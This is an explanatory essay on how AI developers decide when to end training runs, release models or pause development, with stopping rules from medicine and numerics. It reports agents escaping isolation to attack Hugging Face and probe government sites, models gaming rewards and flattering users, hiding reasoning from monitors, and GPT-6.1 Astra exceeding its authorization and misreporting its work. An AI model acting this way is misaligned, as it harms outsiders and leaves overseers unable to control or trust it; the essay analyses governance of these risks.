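# When AI development should stop: how developers decide a model is good enough to release, and whether the lack of an end point is a governance problem

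## What a stopping criterion is, and the three places where AI development could have one

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A small number of companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the cost of training keeps most others out, according to *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026). These companies have working rules for when a round of training ends and for what a model must pass before customers can use it, but no agreed rule for when models are capable enough that they should stop trying to build stronger ones.

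That gap became a public issue in 2026. In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how to halt AI systems, Perez (2026) recounts that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies signed a statement in July asking for some international means of controlling the pace of automated AI development. Two months later Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities, and his counterparts at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI backed it the same day. Pacing, as this approach is now called, means deliberately slowing that growth so that safety work can keep up. It doesn't specify where the growth should end, or whether it should.

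### Stopping rules in medicine and computing

A stopping criterion is a rule, set in advance, for when to end a process. Medicine has some of the most carefully developed stopping criteria.

Researchers testing a new drug have to decide whether to stop the trial early. If the drug is clearly better, continuing the trial keeps some patients on the worse treatment. But if the researchers keep checking the data and stop the first time the drug looks good, the apparent benefit will often be due to chance. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, says that a useless drug has about a 5% chance of meeting the usual standard of evidence if researchers check the data once, and about a 19% chance of meeting it at least once if they check five times.

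The remedy is to set a stricter boundary in the trial's protocol before the trial starts. In one trial quoted in the guideline, the investigators planned to look at the data after 1,000 patients and again after 2,000. At each look they required a P value of 0.001, meaning a useless drug would produce a difference that large only one time in a thousand. They could then use a threshold of 0.049 for the final analysis and keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%.

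The heart-failure trial PARADIGM-HF used such a rule. It compared a new drug with an older one, enalapril, in 8,442 patients. According to the European Society of Cardiology's *PARADIGM HF trial stopped early for benefit*, the monitoring committee could stop the trial only if the new drug showed a strong benefit on both the main combined outcome and deaths from cardiovascular disease. The committee found that the results had crossed that boundary (the blog of the medical journal NEJM quotes its finding), and the trial ended early, in 2014. John McMurray, one of the trial's leaders, discussed the decision in public before he knew the results.

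Even here, the rule is not fully automatic. The CONSORT guideline notes that some researchers treat a crossed boundary as a definite reason to stop, while others treat it as one factor in the decision.

The second example involves no committee. A computer can solve a large system of equations, $Ax = b$, by producing one guess at $x$ after another, each closer to the answer, and at some point it has to quit. Ideally it would quit when the distance to the true solution is small enough. But nobody knows the true solution, or there would be nothing to compute. So, as Netlib's *Stopping Criteria* explains, programs usually measure the residual instead, $r = b - Ax$, which is the amount by which the current guess fails to satisfy the equations. A standard version halts when

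$$\|r\| \le \tau \,(\|A\|\,\|x\| + \|b\|)$$

where the double bars stand for size and $\tau$ is a tolerance that the user picks. Netlib adds two backstops: quit if the error has stopped shrinking or is shrinking too slowly, and quit after a set number of steps whatever happens.

The user has to choose the tolerance, because the mathematics does not determine it. If the user knows the input figures only to one part in a million, a tolerance of about one in a million makes sense, and anything tighter wastes computer time. The boundary in the heart-failure trial likewise reflected a view about how much proof of benefit would justify ending the comparison. In both cases people could say what was good enough because they knew what the result was for. The purposes of a general-purpose AI model are far more open-ended, which is a good part of why "capable enough" is so hard to define.

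### How companies make a frontier model

A training run is one continuous effort to train a model, lasting until the developer ends it. The first stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. Most of the model's knowledge comes from this stage. Engineers track the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites an estimate that the computing power used for top models grew by a factor of about 1.5 billion in fourteen years.

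Reinforcement learning comes later. The developer sets the model tasks, scores its outputs, and adjusts it to favour the kind of output that scores well. The scoring is never perfect, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how models learn to game it, for example by flattering users at the expense of the truth. The developer then tests the model, both for usefulness and for dangerous abilities such as helping with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. In practice the stages overlap, and developers also test models during training.

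Release means making a model available to people outside the company that built it. The company can give some users more access than others. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, with filters that passed requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. A small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers got Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

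A company can also use a model internally, whether or not it ever releases it. The most advanced systems often go into internal use first, and Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know much less about how companies make that decision than about how they decide on releases. Some researchers they cite suspect that many companies have no real procedure for it. Even an unreleased model can speed up the development of its successor, because models have become useful for building other models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, names this usefulness as the main reason AI has advanced so much faster since about the summer of 2026.

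Internal use of a model can also have effects outside the company. In July 2026 OpenAI was internally testing its models' hacking abilities, with reduced safeguards, using about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that can act with software tools). The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another. Perez describes how they found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, where about 700 of them broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI took four days to trace it to its own agents.

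### Three end points that are easy to confuse

A call to "stop" AI development could mean several different things, and arguments about it often slide from one to another.

Stopping could mean ending a training run. Developers have rules for this, such as a computing budget that they set in advance using scaling laws, which are formulas that predict how much a model will improve with more computing power and data. Ending a run doesn't mean that development has ended, because the company can start another run right away.

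Stopping could also mean deciding not to release a model. The rules for this decision are partly about quality and partly about danger. Most leading developers address danger in a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it does when it finds them. A company that decides against release can still use the model internally, or train it further and try again. A release can also be reversed. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from both forms of the model. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both forms from everyone. Fable 5 was back worldwide on July 1. As Anthropic described it, the order covered access to finished models, and nobody took it as an instruction to stop building new ones.

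The last place a stopping criterion could apply is the effort to build more capable models, at one company or at all of them. There is no agreed rule for ending that effort. Some safety frameworks contain language that points towards one, and Ziosi and colleagues found thresholds with consequences as blunt as "stop development". But these commitments belong to individual companies and can be vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found one framework in which the company promises to "pause development when necessary" without saying what would trigger the pause. Such a pause also lasts only until better safeguards are ready, so it doesn't settle how capable a model should ultimately be.

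Amodei (2026) comes closest to stating a condition for a real end. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get there first, the benefits are large, and Amodei believes companies can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise. That may well be sincere, but it falls short of a stopping criterion. The heart-failure trial had a measured quantity, a boundary on it, and a committee to monitor the results. Amodei names no measurement or boundary, and Anthropic itself would judge when to stop, even though stopping would mean giving up its business.

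### Targets, thresholds and limits

Part of the confusion comes from the numbers themselves, because one number can do quite different jobs.

A target is a value to reach, such as the tolerance in the equation-solving routine or a benchmark score that a product team wants before launch. A threshold is a value that triggers some action. Examples are the boundary in PARADIGM-HF and the capability thresholds in safety frameworks, where a certain level of dangerous ability sets off required safeguards or a halt. A limit is a value that nobody is supposed to pass. Ziosi and colleagues give an example from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

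The same value of pretraining loss could serve as a target, a threshold or a limit. A company's engineers could treat it as a target and end the training run when they reach it. Its safety staff could treat it as a threshold and begin a new round of tests there. Several governments could make it a limit by agreeing that no company may go below it, as one proposal from late 2026 would have them do. A developer that has met its target is free to set a harder one, and a developer that has crossed a threshold may only have to add safeguards. Only the limit would restrain AI development as a whole, and several developers would have to share it. It might last only until they meet a stated condition, such as better methods for keeping models under control.

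### Four tests for a governance problem

A missing end point is not a fault in itself. Nobody has settled how fast an aircraft or a computer chip needs to be before engineers should stop improving it. Aviation can do without such a rule because regulators limit the danger of each aircraft. Anyone who thinks AI needs more than limits on the danger of each model has to explain how AI is different.

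The four tests below are a working yardstick for that question. They have no official standing, and a reader could reasonably add to them. On this yardstick the missing end point is a governance problem, meaning one that calls for rules from outside the companies, if all four hold:

1. The costs of carrying on fall on people outside the firm that decides.
2. No firm can solve the problem by stopping alone.
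3. Somebody can write an end point that outsiders can check.
4. Some body has the power to enforce it, or lawmakers could give it that power.

The tests about outside costs and stopping alone show whether companies can safely keep the decision to themselves, while those about checking and enforcement show whether anyone else could do better. For a given end point, it could be unsafe to leave the decision to companies even though nobody else could do better. That would be a serious problem that governance could not fix for now.

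A company that trains a model for too long wastes its own money, whereas Hugging Face had no part in OpenAI's test and still had to deal with the break-in. Amodei says nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he fears that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar flaws could take over much of the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is one executive's forecast, and the incident itself shows only that a developer's test can harm outsiders. Amodei also thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and if he is even partly right, stopping development would harm people outside the companies too.

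Whether it would work for one firm to stop by itself depends on what its rivals do. A firm that stops removes the danger from its own future models, but if its competitors continue at the same speed, the public may be hardly any safer. Under Amodei's September plan, Anthropic could commit by itself to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but limits on the rate of progress would need the whole industry, and eventually other countries, to take part.

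Computing power is an attractive basis for an end point because people can count it in arithmetic operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* builds its proposal for a worldwide pause around thresholds on computing power. But computing power is only a proxy for danger, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using training compute alone. Any fixed number goes out of date as better algorithms get more out of the same computing power, and it doesn't reflect how people will use the model. In the equation-solving example, mathematics guarantees that the true error cannot exceed the residual multiplied by a known kind of factor, but no comparable guarantee connects computing power to harm. A usable end point may not need a guarantee that strong, but it would need a measurement that developers could not easily satisfy while the danger kept growing.

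Enforcement is the least developed of the four in existing US law. When Perez surveyed the field in October 2026, Congress had passed no federal regime for stopping AI, and a June executive order had expressly declined to authorise mandatory government permission for developing new models. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported that six AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as telling companies to press ahead and police themselves. Two weeks earlier, Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had asked whether the industry should police itself, given that the company proposing to slow the race was also winning it.

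Still, the government did get two models withdrawn in June, using export-control powers designed for other purposes. It can therefore intervene, at least against an American company with a finished product. A shared limit would also have to bind companies while a model was still in training, and it would have to cover Chinese developers, whose compliance Amodei himself expects to be hard to verify.

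## When to end a training run

A larger model trained on more text gets better at predicting text. Each improvement costs more than the one before, but the improvements never run out, so the mathematics of training provides no end point. Developers end runs for other reasons, mostly money and time. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training because they were not satisfied that they could do it safely.

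### A loss that keeps falling

The best-known formula for how the loss falls comes from the AI company DeepMind, now Google DeepMind. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and then fitted a formula to the results:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

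Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, $N is the number of parameters (the values inside the model that training adjusts), and $D$ is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. $E$ is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, since nobody can know for certain how a sentence will continue. The term $A/N^{\alpha}$ is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and $B/D^{\beta}$ is the extra loss from its limited training text. $A$ and $B$ set how large these two terms are, and the exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how quickly they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

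The fitted values were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. The first row below uses the size of Chinchilla, a model the team built to test its findings. Each later row doubles both the parameters and the tokens. Training takes roughly $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so each later row needs four times as much computing as the row above it.

| Parameters | Tokens | Operations | Penalty for size | Penalty for training | Predicted loss |
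|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 140 billion | 2.8 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.066 | 0.134 | 1.89 |
| 280 billion | 5.6 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁴ | 0.052 | 0.111 | 1.85 |
| 560 billion | 11.2 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 0.041 | 0.091 | 1.82 |

Each fourfold increase in computing closes about a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and 1.69. Halving the gap in the first row would take roughly a hundred times the computing. The loss keeps falling without ever reaching 1.69, so a developer who waited for it to stop falling would never end the run.

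These constants are dated, and people have questioned whether they were ever accurate. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt that reconstructed part of the original data, argues that the 2022 paper's confidence intervals are implausibly narrow, with one running from 0.454 to 0.455. The second decimal place in the table therefore shouldn't be given much weight, but the argument about stopping needs only the general shape of the curve, which keeps getting flatter without becoming flat.

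Small changes in loss can matter a great deal, so gains that look trivial aren't necessarily a reason to stop training. Chinchilla used the same amount of computing as Gopher, an older DeepMind model with four times as many parameters and about a quarter of the training data. By the formula, their losses should differ by only about 0.05, but Chinchilla scored 67.6% on a test of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. A developer can't tell from the loss how much the next small improvement will matter to a user.

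### How developers fix the end in advance

The formula becomes much more useful once a developer has set a computing budget. Under a fixed budget, doubling the size of the model means halving the number of training tokens. A model that is too small can't make full use of the text, while one that is too large uses up the budget before it has trained on enough text. The best size lies between the two, and Hoffmann and colleagues found it as a clear minimum when they plotted loss against model size.

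Their results overturned a rule from 2020, which held that a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model about five times larger and train it on about twice as much text. The new results showed that both should grow about threefold. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, says the mistake arose because the earlier researchers extrapolated from early stages of training, which made large models with short runs look better than they were. The new rule of thumb is about 20 training tokens per parameter.

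This gives pretraining a true stopping criterion, a number of tokens that the developer sets before the run begins. Changing that number midway is inefficient. Training adjusts the model's parameters in small steps, which engineers shrink on a schedule during the run. Hoffmann and colleagues recommend a schedule about as long as the planned run, with steps ten times smaller by the end. In their experiments, the lowest loss for a given amount of computing always came from a model in the last 15% of its run. Stopping a long run halfway will therefore usually produce a worse model than completing a run planned at half the length.

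But the criterion's value depends on how well the developer chose the budget. A developer can use the formula to divide $100 million of computing sensibly, but must decide some other way whether to spend $100 million or $1 billion.

### What limits the budget

The supply of good text is one constraint. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated in 2022 that a model with a trillion parameters should train on about 21 trillion tokens, and one with ten trillion parameters on about 216 trillion. They noted that these amounts were far beyond what anyone was using at the time. A developer that runs out of good text can generate more with other models or train on the same text again, but it can no longer assume that the formula will hold.

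The cost of serving users often matters more than the cost of training. A company trains a model once and may then run it billions of times, and each run costs more if the model has more parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but it doesn't account for the cost of running the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes how developers train on far more tokens than the rule recommends to get small models that are cheap to run.

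According to the 2022 formula, a model with 10 billion parameters would reach the same loss as Chinchilla after about 14.5 trillion tokens. Training it would take about one and a half times as much computing as training Chinchilla, but producing each answer would take about a seventh as much. This estimate is rough because it applies the formula well beyond the range of the experiments behind it. Still, it helps explain why a developer might keep training a small model long after the textbook stopping point and might decline to train a large one at all.

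### Why GPT-5 used less computing than GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. Before GPT-5, each full generation of GPT had used about 100 times the training compute of the one before. GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, inferred both the comparison and the reasons for it, neither of which OpenAI disclosed.

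On this account, OpenAI had found a better use for its computing power. Developers had typically spent about 100 times as much on pretraining as on post-training, which covers everything after pretraining and consists largely of reinforcement learning. Around September 2024, researchers worked out how to train models to reason at length before answering. These methods let a developer get the same performance with about a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's illustration, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining now needed $20 million, with post-training unchanged at $2 million. Epoch warns that the tenfold figure is a rough estimate from limited data and varies by benchmark.

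That doesn't explain why OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time. Post-training a model that large needs many experiments, which are slower and more expensive than on a smaller model, and good training tasks, which take time to design. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and people had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. Lower serving costs may also have been a reason, but Epoch isn't sure how much they mattered, since OpenAI could have trained a large model and used it to teach a smaller one.

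The limited supply of chips made waiting even harder. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the Epoch analyst Josh You estimates that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at the start of 2025. If GPT-5 had followed the old pattern, its pretraining would have taken around 10²⁷ operations and used about half of those chips for three months. OpenAI also needed the chips for experiments and customers, and Josh You thinks such a run "would be pretty irresponsible". Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University describes the choice as a trade-off between pretraining, post-training and serving users.

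Epoch AI cites projections in which OpenAI's spending on research computing grew from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, most of it outside the final run of any one model. This is a problem for anyone who wants to limit AI by the amount of computing used in a single training run. By that measure, GPT-5 would have looked like a step back, although it was a better model and OpenAI was spending more.

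Epoch expected the exception to be brief. By one estimate it cites, developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. If post-training starts at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months at that rate, and developers would then have no low-compute stage left to expand. Epoch therefore forecast that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

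Whatever the GPT-6 models used, conditions in 2026 differ from those that shaped GPT-5. Reinforcement learning is no longer a small supplement to pretraining, and in August OpenAI was holding back a very large reinforcement learning run for safety reasons. Pretraining also remains important. OpenAI has begun publishing its pretraining losses, and Anthropic considers a six-week delay to one pretraining run a serious sacrifice.

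### When a run has gone on too long

Even a developer with unlimited money would have a reason to keep runs short, because a run that starts later can use better chips and better methods. Suppose that a company wants the best possible model by a fixed date $T$, and that each run is stuck with the technology available when it starts. If the technology improves at a steady rate $g$, a run that starts at time $s$ achieves a total of

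$$(T - s)\,e^{gs}$$

in effective computing. An early start makes the first factor larger, since the run lasts longer. A late start makes the second larger, since the technology is better. The product is greatest when the run lasts exactly $1/g$. If computing becomes twice as effective every year, the best length is about 17 months. If it becomes ten times as effective every year, the best length is about five months, and a company that trains for a whole year will lose to a rival that waited.

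This is a simplification, because developers can change some methods during a run. But it is still fairly safe to conclude that the faster the field moves, the sooner it makes sense to end a run and begin another.

### How reinforcement learning ends

Pretraining loss has a lower limit that no model reaches, but in reinforcement learning a model can get full marks on a fixed set of tasks, after which it can't learn any more from them.

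In a common version of the method, the model tries the same task several times, and training strengthens whatever led to above-average attempts. Suppose a model tries a mathematics problem eight times and gets one point for each correct answer. If four attempts succeed, the average is half a point, and the difference between the successes and the failures shows how to adjust the model. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem. The useful tasks are therefore the ones the model solves only some of the time, and they stop being useful once it has improved enough to solve them every time.

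The developer can then end the run or write harder tasks. Epoch AI lists building new environments, the simulated settings in which models attempt tasks and receive scores, as one limit on how fast reinforcement learning can grow. The supply of tasks thus limits reinforcement learning roughly as the supply of text limits pretraining.

Scores can also level off while many tasks remain unsolved. Engineers may then end the run, just as the equation-solving routine stops when its error shrinks too slowly. But a plateau is hard to interpret, because the model may have learned all it can at its size, the remaining tasks may be too hard for it to make any progress on, or the scoring may be rejecting good answers. Changing the tasks or the scoring could fix the last two problems, so in those cases the model's current level is weak evidence of how capable it could become.

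The most troublesome runs are those in which the scores keep rising for the wrong reason. For example, a model rewarded for code that passes automatic checks might learn to write code that passes them without doing the job. More capable models are better at this. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that such gaming can extend to bypassing safety guardrails when cheating earns a higher score. At that point, more training makes the model worse even though its scores improve.

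To notice this, the developer needs a check that the training doesn't reward, such as reading samples of the model's work or its written reasoning. It can then fix the scoring and restart from a copy of the model saved before the cheating began. Mills, citing unnamed insiders, reports that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for their monitors. If that is common, developers are losing one of their better ways of telling when a run has gone wrong. Outsiders can't easily judge how common it is because they haven't seen these models.

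### OpenAI's pauses in the summer and autumn of 2026

All of the reasons so far are about the developer getting a good model for its money. OpenAI gave a different kind of reason on August 18, 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and early tests suggested that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in the company's safety framework.

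OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The halt was partial, because smaller training runs and tests continued (Fortune, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026).

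OpenAI itself decided to slow work on Astra, though partly under a rule it had written earlier. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. A group of senior staff recommends the safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the result. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI told reporters on August 7 that it could not rule out Astra having reached the Critical level, and that it would slow work until the right safeguards were in place. This is about as close as the industry has come to a written threshold that halts training, but the company could rewrite the threshold, and in August it announced that it was doing so.

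The condition for restarting the largest run was much looser than the one for stopping it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* quotes OpenAI as wanting to "establish more evidence of alignment before proceeding", alignment being the degree to which a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend. Unlike a trial committee's boundary of 0.001, this condition doesn't specify how much evidence is enough, so the people who want to resume the run get to decide.

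OpenAI described the burden on its frontier research as great. The clearest figure is for the new monitoring, which requires about 20% more computing, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The system checks the model's internal activity at every token and aims to raise an alarm within 30 minutes. OpenAI now requires it for reinforcement learning on all its models at or above a certain level of capability. The model that escaped in July had no such monitoring because the company had underestimated what it could do. Because the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing for every later run, over a few years it may well prove a larger burden than a single two-week pause.

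The next halt came on September 25, when OpenAI paused training of its latest models within hours of disclosing that it was reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It told the Associated Press that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The company added that it expected to pause again as new problems emerged. No government had ordered the halt. That week, President Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

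OpenAI later gave a somewhat different account of the cause. On November 30 its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, an essay calling for shared limits on AI. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), they attribute the September pause to an agent that escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running a model. The escape and the government websites may both have played a part. By October 23 OpenAI had described how it was resuming frontier training with stronger defences in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

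Altman and Brockman write that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". That is plausible, since rivals could keep training. But they also argue that careful companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind, and a large competitive loss would support that argument, so they have a reason to emphasize it. Checking the claim would require knowing how long the chips were idle, or what else OpenAI used them for.

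### Anthropic's delayed run

Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the November essay that also rejects a general pause, Amodei writes that the company decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage, in which Amodei stresses that no incident prompted the delay.

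The main purpose was to protect the model's weights, the file of trained parameters a thief would need to copy it, and to improve alignment. Both are easier to do before a run than after, because a model can be worth stealing, or can start causing harm, while it is still in training. An Anthropic spokesperson made a similar point to Mills: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Some insiders Mills spoke to would go further and have companies stop training new models entirely.

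Anthropic again made the decision alone. The passage lists two things to improve but no measurement for either, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic will start the run in January because it has met the new standard or just because the date has arrived. Amodei argues that six weeks is a very substantial loss of time when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

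However, six weeks without pretraining may set the company back by less than six weeks. Its researchers can keep finding better methods during the pause, and a run that starts later can use them. If better methods make computing twice as effective every year, a run that starts six weeks late gets about 8% more out of the same chips. If they make it ten times as effective every year, the gain is about 30%. The new model would still arrive later, but it would be better than the one originally planned. A pause in training delays the frontier by its full length only if the research behind the next run slows down too. Anthropic may have slowed that research somewhat. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post notes that, according to Amodei's essay, the company is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

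## Whether a model works well enough to ship

When a training run ends, the developer must decide whether the new model would serve customers better than the one they already use. Companies make this decision often. In the year after it put GPT-4o into ChatGPT, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model. Each involved another round of post-training that changed the model's personality or helpfulness. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process in unusual detail because the company was explaining how an update had gone badly wrong.

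### From a candidate to a launch

Engineers first build a candidate version of the model by testing many small changes to the training separately, then combining them. They don't yet know how the changes will behave together.

Developers run the candidate model on fixed sets of test questions, which makes its scores easy to compare with those of the current model. OpenAI's sets cover mathematics, programming, conversation, personality and general usefulness, and the company treats the scores as a stand-in for how useful people will find the model. However, fixed questions only reveal the problems their writers had in mind.

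Staff also spend a lot of time using the candidate model, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". These staff know the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave, and they judge whether the answers feel helpful and respectful. Their judgement is hard to put into numbers, but they can notice things that nobody thought to measure.

The review also includes safety tests. In April 2025, the OpenAI tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for invented facts and deception, but it used those results more to track its overall progress than to block launches.

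If the candidate still looks like an improvement, OpenAI runs an A/B test. A small number of users get the new version while the rest keep the old one, and the company compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The results are averages, so if an update slightly pleased most people but seriously harmed one user in a thousand, the harm would barely show. But OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, so one in a thousand would be half a million people.

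The model also has to be cheap and quick enough to run. Customers pay by the token, and a model writes its answer one token at a time, so a model that needs fewer tokens saves money and time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17, 2026, and promoted it partly for its cost and speed. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, the new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points and cost less than a third as much to run, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

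Lower prices explain only part of that saving. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) lists price cuts of 20% on ordinary input and output and 60% on cached input, which is text the system has already processed. Even a customer who bought only cached input would pay 40% of the old price, so the new model must also have used fewer tokens.

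People sometimes prefer a cheaper model to the best one. GPT-6.2 Sol, which OpenAI released at the same time as Astra, scored within half a point of it on a programming test at about a fifth of the cost. OpenAI told customers that many of its own employees use Sol as their default.

Somebody then has to decide whether to release the model. OpenAI's account gives no formula for combining all these results. None is necessary when they agree, but in April 2025 they conflicted.

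### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of memory, fresher data and user feedback. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in reinforcement learning.

The candidate did well on most test sets, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't name the problem as sycophancy, the tendency to flatter people and agree with them, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company's launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

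OpenAI had good numbers for the update, but a few people were uneasy about it. The company launched it because users had reacted positively.

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see a problem with the model's behavior. The model was flattering people, and also endorsing their doubts, feeding their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

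The update violated a standard OpenAI had already written down. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune (2025) that the Model Spec has an entire section on how the model shouldn't be sycophantic. The people deciding on the launch had no measure of whether the model met that standard.

OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so rewarding the model for a thumbs-up probably made the flattery worse. The A/B trial also counted thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI was checking the model with the same kind of signal it had used to train it, and the result is less reassuring than it must have looked at the time. The testers' unease was valuable because the training had not rewarded the model for pleasing them.

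OpenAI later called the launch "the wrong call", and it is easy to agree in hindsight, but before a release it is hard to know when a vague worry should outweigh a measured gain. Experts who spend days with a new model will often find something that feels off, and a company that stopped every time they did would ship very little.

In response, OpenAI promised to treat hallucination (stating invented facts as true), deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a rough proxy or testers' judgement and the A/B test looked good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its launch checks and planned an optional early trial for users willing to give direct feedback. These changes did not specify how much deception would be enough to block a launch.

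### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

Nearly seventeen months later, OpenAI cancelled a release largely because the model was deceptive. GPT-6.1 Astra was due in October 2026 as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, and OpenAI planned to use it in ChatGPT and its programming tool, Codex. The new model was expected to be a major improvement, especially in working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied*). The Wall Street Journal reported the cancellation on September 28, and OpenAI confirmed it the same day (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

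Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, gave the reasons for cancelling the launch in a statement quoted by Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*. Jain said the model had improved in some respects, including "laziness", but had fallen short on "staying within scope and authorization" and on how it reported its work to users. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* that Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations covering these problems.

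Exceeding a task and failing to report it are worse together than either is alone. Suppose a user asks an agent to repair one page of a website, and the agent also loosens the site's access controls because that makes the job easier. The user can undo the change if the agent reports it, but if the agent reports only the repair, the site stays exposed and nobody knows. An agent that works for longer without supervision, as GPT-6.1 Astra could, has more chances to do this.

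OpenAI cancelled the release but planned to use the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). It also sold GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model from the same generation. GPT-6.2 Astra arrived seven weeks after the cancellation, so customers waited between two and seven weeks longer than OpenAI had originally planned for a better Astra.

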